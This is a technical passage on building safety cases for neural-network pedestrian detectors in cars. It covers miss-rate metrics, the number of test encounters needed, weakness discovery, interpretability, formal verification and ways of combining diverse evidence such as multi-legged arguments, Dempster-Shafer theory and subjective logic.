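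Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, groups the pedestrians by braking distance instead. The foreground extends to 24 metres, for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, and the background to 48 metres, for 50 km/h. (The printed formula gives 22 and 45 metres, so the groups are slightly wider than necessary.) A person counts as clearly visible if objects or other people hide no more than half of their body. Feifel also separates ghost detections from boxes that fit a real person badly, since a badly fitting box still shows that somebody is there.

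The table compares four versions of one detector, which differ in the part that extracts features from the image. The right-hand column is also a log-average, but only ghosts count as false boxes.

| Feature extractor | Standard miss rate | Miss rate for clearly visible people within 24 m |
|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 10.9% | 1.56% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 2.30% |
| MDLA | 9.6% | 2.61% |
| HRNet | 8.8% | 0.13% |

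HRNet is best on both measures, but the other three rank in opposite orders on the two. A team that found HRNet too slow and relied on the standard score would choose MDLA, which does worst on the people closest to the car. The order changes again if every false box is counted, so a safety case has to state which false boxes its figures include.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. The test images contain 416 clearly visible people in the foreground, so each accounts for 0.24 percentage points. HRNet's 0.13% corresponds to less than one person, which is possible because a geometric mean drops sharply when the miss rate at some settings is close to zero. The car uses only one score threshold, so the safety case should report the number of misses at that threshold.

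Feifel then retrained the detectors and used the new measure to decide which stage of training to keep. MDLA's foreground figure fell from 2.61% to 1.16%. Part of this improvement may not be real, because Feifel used the same images to choose the network and to score it. The visibility filter also excludes a child who is more than half hidden behind a parked car. Such children are among the people who most need the brake, so the team must report results for them separately.

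### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a network's true miss rate is exactly a, the highest rate the team could accept. If the encounters are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a miss is (1 − a)ⁿ. The team wants this probability to be no higher than d, the accepted risk of passing a network that is no better than the limit:

(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d

n × ln(1 − a) ≤ ln d

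n ≥ ln d ÷ ln(1 − a)

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − a) is negative. With d = 0.05, the team needs 2,995 encounters without a miss for a = 10⁻³ and 29,956 for a = 10⁻⁴. When a is small, this number is close to 3 ÷ a, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A single miss makes the test much longer. The same reasoning, with the probability of at most one or two misses in place of none, gives these numbers:

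| Misses in the test | Encounters for a limit of 10⁻³ | Encounters for a limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

One miss in 2,995 encounters supports a limit of only about 0.0016. The team can't simply add another 1,747 encounters after seeing the miss, because that would give the network two chances to pass and raise the risk of accepting a network at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. The test plan should therefore fix the number of encounters and the permitted misses in advance. If the developers retrain the network to correct the miss, the count starts again from zero.

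A test that allows no misses also rejects many good networks. A network with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. Allowing up to two misses in 6,294 encounters raises its chance of passing to 39%, with the same protection against accepting a bad network.

In the example budget, a situation that only the automatic brake can resolve occurs once every 100 hours of driving, so collecting 2,995 such situations would take about 300,000 hours. The team will have to use ordinary encounters instead, in which the driver brakes in time, and argue that the people in them are no easier to detect than those in the situations that only the automatic brake can resolve.

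The encounters must also reflect what the car will meet on the road. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes tests that assess reliability from tests that look for bugs. Deliberately collecting encounters with people in dark coats at dusk helps to find bugs, but the team must weight the results by condition, as described earlier, before using them to estimate the miss rate on the road.

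### Testing a threshold in another condition

The bound applies to a count of independent encounters. If the team counts dependent images instead, inconclusive data can look conclusive. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) show how large this effect can be. They asked whether a threshold that keeps wrong detections within a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, still does so in another, such as rain.

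The detector, which finds cars in lidar data, is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting points. It reports a car if at least three of the networks find it. One measure of uncertainty rises as the networks disagree about the car's bounding box, and another rises as they become less confident that a car is there. The software rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames.

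Patel and Jung selected a threshold by starting with the strictest candidate and loosening it for as long as they could conclude from the data, with a 5% risk of error, that the limit held. They then applied the threshold unchanged to data from the other condition and calculated a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target was applicable in that condition if the whole interval lay below the limit, and not applicable if the whole interval lay above it; otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

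They compared near cars with far cars, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes, two public data sets that each had their own detector. They tested limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, and had also planned to test 0.1% and 0.01%, but could not select a threshold for either. With both uncertainty measures, both directions of each change and five random divisions of the data, they had 240 outcomes.

Treating every frame as independent made 168 of the 240 outcomes decisive. Only 5 were decisive when each recorded sequence was treated as one unit, and all 5 showed that a limit of 10% held on nuScenes. The second count is more trustworthy because frames from the same sequence are not independent.

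The zero-failure bound explains the collapse. For a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold requires 299 sequences without a wrong detection, and testing it requires 368 because the 5% error probability is split between both directions. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, and only 24 of them show rain in daylight.

In rain, the average share of wrong detections rose from 0.09 to 0.17, despite a threshold selected to limit it to 10%. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of separation, also rose, from 0.844 to 0.856. Both can rise because the area measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong detections above correct ones, whereas the share also depends on how many wrong detections there are.

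For example, suppose a threshold accepts 50% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, about 9% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 are wrong, as in the rain data, almost 13% of the accepted detections are wrong, even though the threshold separates correct from wrong detections equally well. In the study, wrong detections also became more concentrated in frames with few accepted detections, which raised the average further. The rain scenes came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause. The finding also depends on counting frames as independent.

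A threshold can stop working even when separation improves. Patel and Jung took a threshold based on disagreement between boxes and moved it from nuScenes to KITTI. The area under the curve rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI. As a result, a threshold selected for a 10% limit accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A supplier who reports only the area under the curve has therefore not shown that a threshold will work in a new condition.

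Thresholds that did meet the 1% limit in a new condition accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a detector can meet the limit by reporting almost nothing. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument also needs a target for missed objects. For the pedestrian brake, this target is more urgent than the 1% limit because it restricts how often the car fails to react to a person.

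### Results per slice and the search for weak slices

The bound applies to each slice as well as to the whole test. If the contract permits the network to miss 1 in 100 wheelchair users at night, the team needs 299 independent encounters with wheelchair users at night and no misses. Testers can start with the slices in the data specification, but the network may be weak in a combination that nobody listed.

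Slice discovery methods search for such combinations automatically. In an example from *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), one such method, Spotlight, searched an image classifier's results on 202,599 celebrity portraits. The classifier was wrong on 5.6% of them. Five slices with under 8% of the portraits contained three quarters of the errors, and the worst slice had an error rate of 92%. Spotlight does not describe what the portraits in a slice have in common, so a person has to work that out before anyone can collect more data or restrict the operational design domain.

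*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* proposes a method that starts with attributes chosen by safety experts. A large general-purpose model labels every image with these attributes, and a search algorithm looks for combinations on which the tested vision model makes unusually many errors. Each weakness found this way comes with a description, such as "dark clothing, twilight", that engineers can use in a safety argument. The researchers tested the method on four image collections, including street scenes from Cityscapes and BDD100k.

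The automatic labels contain errors that can hide a weakness in the network. Suppose 10% of pedestrians wear dark coats, and the network misses 10% of these pedestrians but only 1% of everyone else. If the labelling model correctly labels 90% of the people in dark coats but also mislabels 5% of the others as wearing them, a third of the people in the "dark coat" group don't belong there. The measured miss rate for the group is then 7% instead of 10%. The method includes a correction for such errors, but the team still needs people to check a sample of the labels.

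Searching many slices also produces false alarms. The seven attributes in the earlier example allow 2,304 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of looking weak by accident, about 115 would. The team should confirm a suspected weakness on new recordings before retraining the network or claiming to have found the cause.

### Coverage of situations and of network states

One way to judge whether a test covers enough kinds of input is to measure semantic coverage, such as the share of all possible combinations of three listed attributes that occur in the test. The gaps this reveals are easy to understand, such as the lack of any recording of a crouching person in heavy rain. But the measure can't reveal gaps involving attributes that aren't on the list.

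The other approach measures coverage of the network's internal states. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons, the network's computing units, that at least one test image activates above a chosen level. Researchers took the idea from conventional software testing, where testers record which lines of code their tests have executed. Tests can't reveal an error in a line they never run, and a neuron that stayed inactive during testing might likewise cause errors on the road.

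Critics object that nobody knows what level of neuron coverage is enough. A test set can activate every neuron without including a wheelchair user. It can also activate two neurons separately but never together, and the network may miss a person only when both are active. Counting combinations does not solve the problem, because a layer with only 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, and any real test set covers practically none of them.

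The result also depends on the chosen activation level. Raising it lowers the coverage for the same test and network. A team can still use neuron coverage to pick additional images, for example by preferring those that activate neurons in new ways. It should then check whether these images reveal more misses than the same number chosen at random. A reviewer cannot estimate a miss rate from a figure such as "95% neuron coverage", but can at least use a list of untested situations to decide what to record next.

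### Concepts, rules and heatmaps

Concept analysis tests whether anything inside the network corresponds to a human idea such as "head". In the method that Schwalbe adapted for object detectors, an engineer chooses one layer and trains a small linear model on that layer's output to mark the heads in an image. The detector does not change, and a small number of labelled images is enough. If the linear model finds heads in new images, the layer contains the necessary information. The linear model's weights then represent the concept, and engineers can compare them with the weights for other concepts.

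A good result does not prove that the detector uses this information, because the layer may represent heads clearly while later layers rely mainly on the nearest traffic light. Engineers can test this by suppressing the head signal in that layer and counting how many bounding boxes disappear.

The same small models can also be used to check rules. Schwalbe uses fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Take the rule that a head belongs to a pedestrian. If the head model gives 0.9 at some location and the detector gives only 0.2 for a pedestrian there, a common definition assigns the rule the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3. This low value suggests that the network may have missed a pedestrian. The check needs no labels for the new image, so it can run in the car, and it revealed a substantial number of errors in Schwalbe's experiments. It fails when the head model also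 misses the person, which is plausible because the head model and the detector depend on the same layers.

In rule extraction, Schwalbe combines the outputs of the concept models into a simpler, readable model that imitates the network. One rule might be that a head above a torso indicates a pedestrian. An inspector can quickly recognise a bad rule, but even good rules describe the network only as far as the imitation is accurate. If the simpler model and the network disagree on 1% of pedestrians, that is ten times the permitted miss rate, and all the dangerous misses could be in that 1%.

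Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most influenced an output. If the heatmap for a pedestrian detection highlights the traffic light and not the pedestrian, the team has good reason to suspect the network's logic. A convincing heatmap is much weaker evidence that the logic is sound, because some methods produce almost the same picture when random numbers replace the trained weights. Those methods show the outlines in the image more than the network's reasoning.

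Changing the image and running the network again is more informative. The testers could remove the traffic light from 500 images in which the network detects a pedestrian. If the network no longer detects the pedestrian in 40 of them, 8% of these detections depend on the light. Editing leaves traces that may also disturb the network, so the testers should also remove an unrelated object of the same size, such as a shop sign, and compare the results. This provides a measure for the reasoning claim that the developers can try to reduce, although it covers only the dependence they thought of testing.

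### A detector built around body parts

Developers can build concepts into the network instead of searching for them after training. Feifel first tried a detector that learns typical examples of pedestrians by itself and compares each part of a new image with them. It detected people well, but the images closest to each learned example had nothing obvious in common, so inspectors could not tell what the examples represented.

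The next version uses body parts chosen in advance: head, torso, arm and leg. For each part, the network learns a point in the space of its internal features. Training pulls the features of real heads towards the "head" point and pushes everything else away. The network labels part of an image as a head if its features lie within a certain distance of that point. An inspector can measure how well the groups are separated on a scale from −1 to 1. On synthetic images, the network scored 0.91 on Feifel's strict version of this measure, compared with −0.19 for a similar detector without the additional training.

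The clearer structure made almost no difference to the number of misses. At a rate of 0.1 ghost detections per image, the new detector missed 2.06% of the clearly visible people in the foreground, and the other detector missed 2.26%. At one false box of any kind per image, the new detector missed 1.92% and the other 1.73%. The test included 2,083 such people, so each difference amounts to about four people. Feifel takes this as evidence that an interpretable detector need not perform worse. Neither detector would be ready to control the brake, since 0.1 ghost detections per image at 20 images a second means two every second.

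Feifel also applied the detector, trained only on synthetic images, to real streets in Cityscapes. The log-average miss rate for clearly visible people in the foreground rose from 2.44% to 9.98%. A comparable detector trained on labelled Cityscapes images reached 0.24%, so the rise was not simply due to the real images being harder. The measure of separation fell only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.82, so inspecting the network's internal structure alone would have revealed little of this fourfold increase in the miss rate.

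Additional training on unlabelled real images reduced the rate to 3.09%. Built-in concepts helped with the change from synthetic to real images, since the detector without them had a rate of 11.74% before this training. They are useful evidence for the reasoning claim but cannot replace a test on real recordings.

### Corruption and adversarial tests

The simplest stability test is to add realistic disturbances to recordings that the network already handles correctly. Testers might add noise, blur, fog or lens dirt at several strengths and count the pedestrians the network then misses. Feifel shows an image in which adding scattered black and white pixels causes a modern detector to miss the person directly in front of the car.

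The bound also helps to plan these tests. In an earlier example, the network was allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 pedestrians when the lens was dirty. Showing that it meets this limit takes 299 independent encounters without a miss. Adding 50 patterns of dirt to the same encounter does not produce 50 independent results. The testers also need some recordings made through a dirty lens to check that the artificial dirt has a similar effect.

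When Feifel changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of synthetic images, the strict measure of separation between body parts fell by at most 0.11, with the largest drop for hue. This suggests that the network's internal structure is fairly stable, but it does not measure how many more pedestrians the detector missed.

In adversarial testing, the tester looks for the worst disturbance instead of a typical one. The tester sets a limit, for example that no pixel may change by more than 1% of its range. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the image in whatever direction lowers the pedestrian's score most. If the box disappears, the tester has proved that the network is unstable at this image. The network may still be unstable if the box remains, because a better algorithm might succeed.

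Dong and colleagues argue that checking only whether a harmful disturbance exists does not show how common such disturbances are, and that searching for very rare ones can take a lot of computing time. They prefer to estimate the proportion of disturbances that cause an error and weight the results by how often the car will meet each kind of input. This fits an error budget better because the budget permits a small number of failures. The estimate still needs a realistic distribution of disturbances, and one that treats every pixel as independent describes sensor noise better than it describes fog.

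### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove that no disturbance within a given limit makes the box around the pedestrian disappear, which an unsuccessful adversarial search cannot do. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the task as finding a guaranteed lower bound on an output for a whole set of inputs. If the lower bound on the pedestrian's score is above the threshold for braking, the network detects the pedestrian in every image in that set.

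Many methods calculate the bound layer by layer. The simplest, interval propagation, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every neuron. Suppose the brightness of a pixel can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. One neuron doubles it, a second passes it on unchanged, and the score is the first value minus the second. The score always equals the brightness, so it cannot fall below 0.4. Interval propagation gives 0.8 to 1.2 for the first neuron and 0.4 to 0.6 for the second, so its worst case is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the brake needs a score of at least 0.3, the network is safe for every permitted brightness, but interval propagation cannot prove it.

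The error arises because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same pixel. *Verified SHAP* (2026) also describes linear bound propagation, which works backwards from the output and expresses the bounds as linear functions of the input. In this small example, it finds the exact minimum of 0.4. In larger networks, its bounds are usually still too loose, so verification tools split the problem into cases and compute tighter bounds for each.

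The number of cases can double with each neuron whose behavior is undecided. In the most common type of network, a neuron passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. If 50 neurons could do either within the permitted disturbance, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good tools can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For a two-megapixel camera, a first layer with 32 filters at half resolution already produces 16 million values. If only one in 10,000 of these were undecided, there would be 1,600 undecided values.

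Verification therefore has no single limit on the number of neurons, because the limit also depends on how many pixels can change and by how much. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the following year's competition, which again aimed to compare tools by scalability and speed. A team that wants to use such a tool should try it on its own detector and report how many images the tool completed a proof for, and up to what disturbance.

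Verification is more practical for small parts of the pedestrian braking system. If a separate small network uses a few dozen numbers, such as the positions and speeds of detected people, to decide whether to brake, engineers may be able to prove that it always brakes for someone within a certain distance. For the camera network, they can simplify the problem by varying only one quantity, such as the brightness of the whole image.

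Even with faster tools, a proof needs an exact description of the permitted inputs, which nobody can give for pedestrians in general. Engineers can prove that the network still detects a pedestrian in a particular image when every pixel changes by up to 1%, but they would need a separate proof for the next image, in which the pedestrian has taken another step. A thousand such proofs still cover only a sample of images, and the team has to show that the sample represents what the car will encounter on the road.

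## Combining different kinds of evidence

Before release, someone has to judge whether all the evidence together is enough. For the pedestrian brake, the evidence might include labelling guidelines, a test of 3,000 encounters without a miss, the share of misses that a monitor catches, and 500 images from which the testers removed the traffic lights. Nobody can simply add these up, because they measure different things and some depend on the same recordings.

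### Three premises for diverse evidence

Schwalbe and colleagues give three reasons for combining evidence from development, safeguards and testing. Tests cannot cover an open world, and there is too little field experience to rely on best practice alone. A test result also holds only for images close to the tested one, and nobody knows how close they have to be.

A representative test can put an upper limit on the miss rate without covering every situation, so the premise about the open world, though true, proves less than it seems to. Such a test is difficult because it must be both representative and very large. In the example budget, perception as a whole may fail once in 100,000 encounters, and showing this directly would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

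The limited reach of each test result matters most when engineers pick test cases by hand and let each one represent a class, such as one crouching person at dusk for all crouching people at dusk. This assumes that the network behaves similarly across the class. A random sample doesn't need that assumption, so its count of misses is valid even if the network behaves erratically between tested images.

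The premise about field experience has become the most outdated since 2020, because many more cars now use neural networks for perception. But their record on the road reflects the whole product. It rarely shows how many times a particular labelling guideline or training method kept a network from missing a pedestrian, which is the evidence needed to rely on that practice in a safety case.

Each kind of evidence has gaps, and combining several kinds helps only to the extent that their gaps differ. For example, if the test data, the training data and the monitor's data all come from the same dry summer, none of the three kinds of evidence covers rain.

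### Six claim points and four categories

Schwalbe and colleagues describe their classification as a refinement of earlier work that identified six types of evidence. In that work, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), marked six points in a safety case where a reader needs a further argument before accepting the step:

- The assumptions about the operational design domain and the neighbouring components are valid.
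- The performance requirements in the contract are sufficient for the safety of the system.
- The training process, the type of model and its settings lead to a network that meets its requirements.
- The training data are sufficient for this.
- The test data are sufficient to support the performance claim.
- The results obtained with the test data are sufficient to support it.

These "assurance claim points" come from Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, who started from the premise that both evidence and argument are typically imperfect. The points are places for evidence more than types of evidence, so the same evidence can be relevant at more than one point. For instance, the rules for dividing the data matter for both the training data and the test data.

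In 2022, Burton and the other co-authors of the pedestrian-detection contract proposed four categories, which are closer to a classification of documents.

| Category | Example for the pedestrian brake | Place in the scheme of Schwalbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | No misses in 3,000 encounters | Verification and validation |
| Insufficiencies | 8% of detections depend on a nearby traffic light | Verification and validation |
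| Design-time controls | More recordings of wheelchair users in the training data | Creation of the network |
| Operation-time controls | The share of misses that the monitor catches | Mechanisms in the component and the system |

The 2022 scheme differs mainly in separating the measured failure rate from the search for particular weaknesses. This separation is useful because a weakness can make the measured rate unreliable, as in the earlier example of test encounters recorded mostly near traffic lights.

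### Evidence that other evidence can be trusted

A low count of missed people supports the claim that the network rarely misses anyone, while an audit of the labels only gives reason to trust that count. A safety case should present these two kinds of evidence separately, because more evidence about label quality does not lower the miss rate.

Burton and colleagues write the link between a measurement and the claim as an implication:

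measured value on the sample > measurement target ⇒ probability that the guarantees hold > required performance

The arrow needs its own support. The paper derives four questions about it and applies them to testing on a labelled data set and to an exhaustive search for harmful disturbances around chosen images.

| Question | Testing on a labelled data set | Exhaustive search around chosen images |
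|---|---|---|
| Can the method find the relevant faults? | It gives an overall rate but can overlook systematic faults and instability | It finds instability, but only under the disturbances that the engineers define |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares biases with the training data and may lack rare cases | The result depends heavily on which images the engineers choose |
| Does the measurement track the required performance? | Yes for realistic inputs, if the cameras in the test and in the car match | The connection is unclear |
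| Do the results extend to all inputs? | Only as far as the size and distribution of the data allow | Only with further assumptions |

The methods complement each other in finding faults, since one can find instability that the other overlooks. But if the engineers take the images for the search from the test set, combining the methods adds no evidence about representativeness.

Burton and colleagues also looked inside a small detector trained on CityPersons, a collection of street images with labelled pedestrians. They picked out ten internal channels that respond to the lower half of the body and compared their activity with and without a mask over that half. On 383 images from Munich, each channel was active for 80 to 85% of the unmasked people and for 5 to 25% of the masked ones. Counting misses among partly hidden pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence. The finding suggests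 that the test set needs people with hidden legs as well as hidden heads, since a label such as "50% occluded" doesn't distinguish between the two. The experiment doesn't measure how many people the detector misses when their legs are hidden, so it supports changing the test but doesn't show how safe the detector is.

### Two lines of argument with a shared assumption

Suppose the team has two lines of argument for the claim that the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. The encounter test leaves 5% doubt. A separate argument from the training data and the inspection of the network leaves 10%. Doubt here means the probability that a line of argument fails to establish the claim, and the team cautiously treats the claim as false if both fail. If they fail independently, the joint doubt is

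0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Now suppose both lines rely on the same data specification to list every relevant kind of pedestrian, and there is a 2% chance that the list has a serious gap. That gap would defeat both lines, and its 2% is already part of the 5% and the 10%. If the list is sound, the doubt that remains in each line is

(0.05 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.031 and (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.082

The joint doubt is therefore

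0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031 × 0.082 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%

This is more than four times the figure for independent lines, and nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption. The team can also use the calculation to decide what to do next. Halving the remaining doubt in the weaker line lowers the total only to 2.1%, while halving the chance of a gap in the list lowers it to about 1.2%. A third line of argument with 10% doubt of its own brings the total to 2.0% if it relies on the same list, but to 0.2% if it is independent of everything else. An independent third line could come from fleet recordings that the team selected without using the list.

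### The theory of multi-legged arguments

Nuclear safety engineers faced this problem long before carmakers did. The safety case for the software that shuts down the British reactor Sizewell B used two separate lines of argument, called legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds.

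They start with a single leg that relies on testing. If a system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, the tester can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests represent real use. Let α be the doubt that comes from the limited number of tests and p the probability that the assumption about real use is false. If the claim counts as false whenever the assumption is false, then

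doubt ≤ α × (1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice the doubt from the test result alone. More tests can reduce α almost to zero, but the doubt never falls below p. A second leg can bring the doubt below p if it doesn't depend on the same assumption.

Bloomfield and Littlewood illustrate the benefit with α and p both at 10%.

| Argument | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
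| One testing leg | 81% |
| Two testing legs whose assumptions are always false together | 81% |
| Two testing legs, 5% chance that both assumptions are false | 85.5% |
| Two testing legs, 1% chance that both assumptions are false | 89.1% |
| A testing leg and a proof leg with independent assumptions | 98.1% |

The figures for two testing legs cannot exceed 90%, because the calculation is based on the cautious assumption that two sound legs support the claim no more strongly than one. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, confidence with independent assumptions would be 97.2%. Bloomfield and Littlewood call that view perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

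The proof leg brings the largest gain. It shows that a program contains no faults if its specification is correct, and gives 90% confidence on its own. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent because nobody can write the specification, and the available proofs cover only small changes to particular images. The network's safety case is therefore closer to the rows with two testing legs, where most of the benefit depends on how often the two assumptions fail together.

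That probability is likely higher than the product of the individual probabilities. Bloomfield and Littlewood argue that a false assumption suggests that the people who made it don't understand the problem well, which makes their other assumptions more doubtful. They cite a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world checked each other's work and still overestimated the accuracy of their results.

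A team can try to do better than independence by designing the second leg around the weaknesses of the first. If the main worry about the encounter test is its labels, the second leg could use a test track where the testers know where every dummy stands. This would avoid wrong labels but have other weaknesses, such as how little dummies resemble people. However, Bloomfield and Littlewood think legs with weaker assumptions probably need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

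### When good results lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, replaced these simple formulas with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. In their example, one leg of the argument is a formal check of a program against its specification, and the other is a test in which an oracle, which decides whether an output is right, finds no failures. The specification and the oracle may both be wrong, and the two errors may be related.

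In one plausible case, each of the two legs of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Together they leave 4.5%, which is a large improvement but still more than the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

Another of their calculations shows how much the doubt depends on how often the specification and the oracle are wrong together. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the formal check is always correct when the specification is right. After 4,602 tests without a failure, the doubt is 0.02% if the two are never wrong together and 9.8% if they are always wrong together.

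Surprisingly, the model also shows that a successful formal check can slightly lower the confidence gained from testing when errors in the specification and the oracle are strongly related. This is because, in the model, a program always passes a check against a wrong specification but may fail one against a right specification. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification more likely, and with it a wrong oracle, which weakens the evidence from testing.

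Testing alone can have the same effect. In one example, an expert is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. The program then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. The expert had considered the program good but not perfect, and the assumed failure rate implied about seven failures in that many tests. A perfect result is so surprising that the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%.

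Littlewood and Wright searched for such parameter values by computer and take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. The mechanism is still relevant to the pedestrian detector, because labels are the oracle in its test. If earlier versions missed 1 in 500 pedestrians and a slightly retrained one misses none in 10,000 encounters, the team should check the labels before trusting the result.

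### Dempster-Shafer combination

In ordinary probability, a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%, so 80% for the claim means 20% against it. Dempster-Shafer theory lets each piece of evidence divide the 100% among "true", "false" and "don't know". To combine two pieces of evidence, Dempster's rule multiplies every share of one by every share of the other.

Suppose the encounter test gives 0.8 to true and 0.2 to don't know, while the training records give 0.5 to each.

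| | Training records: true (0.5) | Training records: don't know (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Test: true (0.8) | 0.40 true | 0.40 true |
| Test: don't know (0.2) | 0.10 true | 0.10 don't know |

The combined belief is 0.9, with 0.1 left for "don't know". The rule assumes the sources are independent. If someone entered the same test report twice under different names, belief would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 without any new information.

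Contradictory evidence causes a different problem, because the combined result can hide the contradiction. Suppose a report of a near-accident gives 0.6 to false and 0.4 to don't know. Combining it with the previous result produces 0.36 for true, 0.06 for false and 0.04 for don't know. The other 0.54 goes to the impossible combination of true and false. Dempster's rule discards this part and divides the rest by 0.46, which gives 0.78 for true, 0.13 for false and 0.09 for don't know. A reader who sees only the 0.78 doesn't learn that more than half of the product was contradictory.

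Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, found a weakness that has nothing to do with the rule's arithmetic. Their detector sometimes draws boxes that are too small to cover the whole pedestrian. As a remedy, software makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, the largest corrections that any box in their small example needed. The goal is that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian on the road. Two claims support it:

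- The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.
- On the training data, the enlarged box always covers the labelled box.

With 100% confidence in both claims, Dempster's rule gives 100% confidence in the goal. Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formal logic and tried to prove it with theorem-proving software. The proof failed, even though they had interpreted "faithfully represent" so strongly that any behaviour seen on the training data also had to hold on the road. The argument lacked the claim that the labelled box covers the actual pedestrian. If labellers regularly cut off outstretched arms, both original claims can be true while the goal is false. The proof succeeded once they added this claim and a rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

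They conclude that a combined figure is at most an upper bound on confidence. The same objection applies to multiplying ordinary probabilities, or to any other method that takes the diagram as given. A team should therefore look for missing claims before calculating anything. One way is to write the argument in formal logic, but this is practical only for parts with precise terms, such as "covers", and it will not show whether the list of pedestrians is complete.

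### Subjective logic and overstated metrics

Subjective logic builds on Dempster-Shafer theory and offers different rules for different situations. Its supporters attribute many of the odd results of Dempster's rule to people using it where another rule would fit. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, the probability assumed before any evidence. For r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are

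belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. It shrinks as the evidence grows, whether the evidence is good or bad.

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) applies this to a network that recognises German traffic signs. It looks at construction signs, because an automated highway function would have to return control to the driver when it detects one. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. The formulas turn this result into a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

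They then discounted the opinion according to how much they trusted the measurement. If B is the belief that a measurement is trustworthy, the rule multiplies the measurement's belief and disbelief by B and assigns the rest to uncertainty. They had two reasons for distrust: the scores were poorly calibrated, and the data left gaps in coverage of the operational design domain. They tried a range of assumed values for coverage instead of measuring it.

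| Factors included | Cautious estimate of the share of signs recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Number of test images | 95.6% |
| Also calibration | 94% |
| Also 99% data coverage | 91% |
| 90% data coverage instead | 70% |

The cautious estimates are the lower ends of what Herd and Burton call 95% intervals. Recalculating the interval for 470 out of 480 gives a lower end of about 96.2%, and their 95.6% fits a 99% interval better. They also report an uncertainty of 0.0002 for calibration, but their formula gives 0.004. With both corrections, the lower end after calibration is still about 94%, which supports their main point that the plain 98% is an overstatement.

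The choice of discounts is easier to dispute. The count already includes the 10 missed signs, and adjusting the scores without changing which class ranks highest would leave it at 10. Calibration matters for a monitor that uses the scores, but it isn't clear why it should cast doubt on the number of signs the network recognised. Herd and Burton say that further studies must show how well the resulting distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

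Discounting makes low failure rates especially hard to support. Suppose the pedestrian detector passes 3,000 encounters without a miss, and the team has 98% belief in the labels and the selection of encounters. Discounting raises the uncertainty from 0.0007 to about 0.021, as if the test had contained only about 95 encounters. The result then supports a miss rate of about 3%, thirty times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The team would need almost perfect trust in its data to support that limit, however many encounters it recorded.

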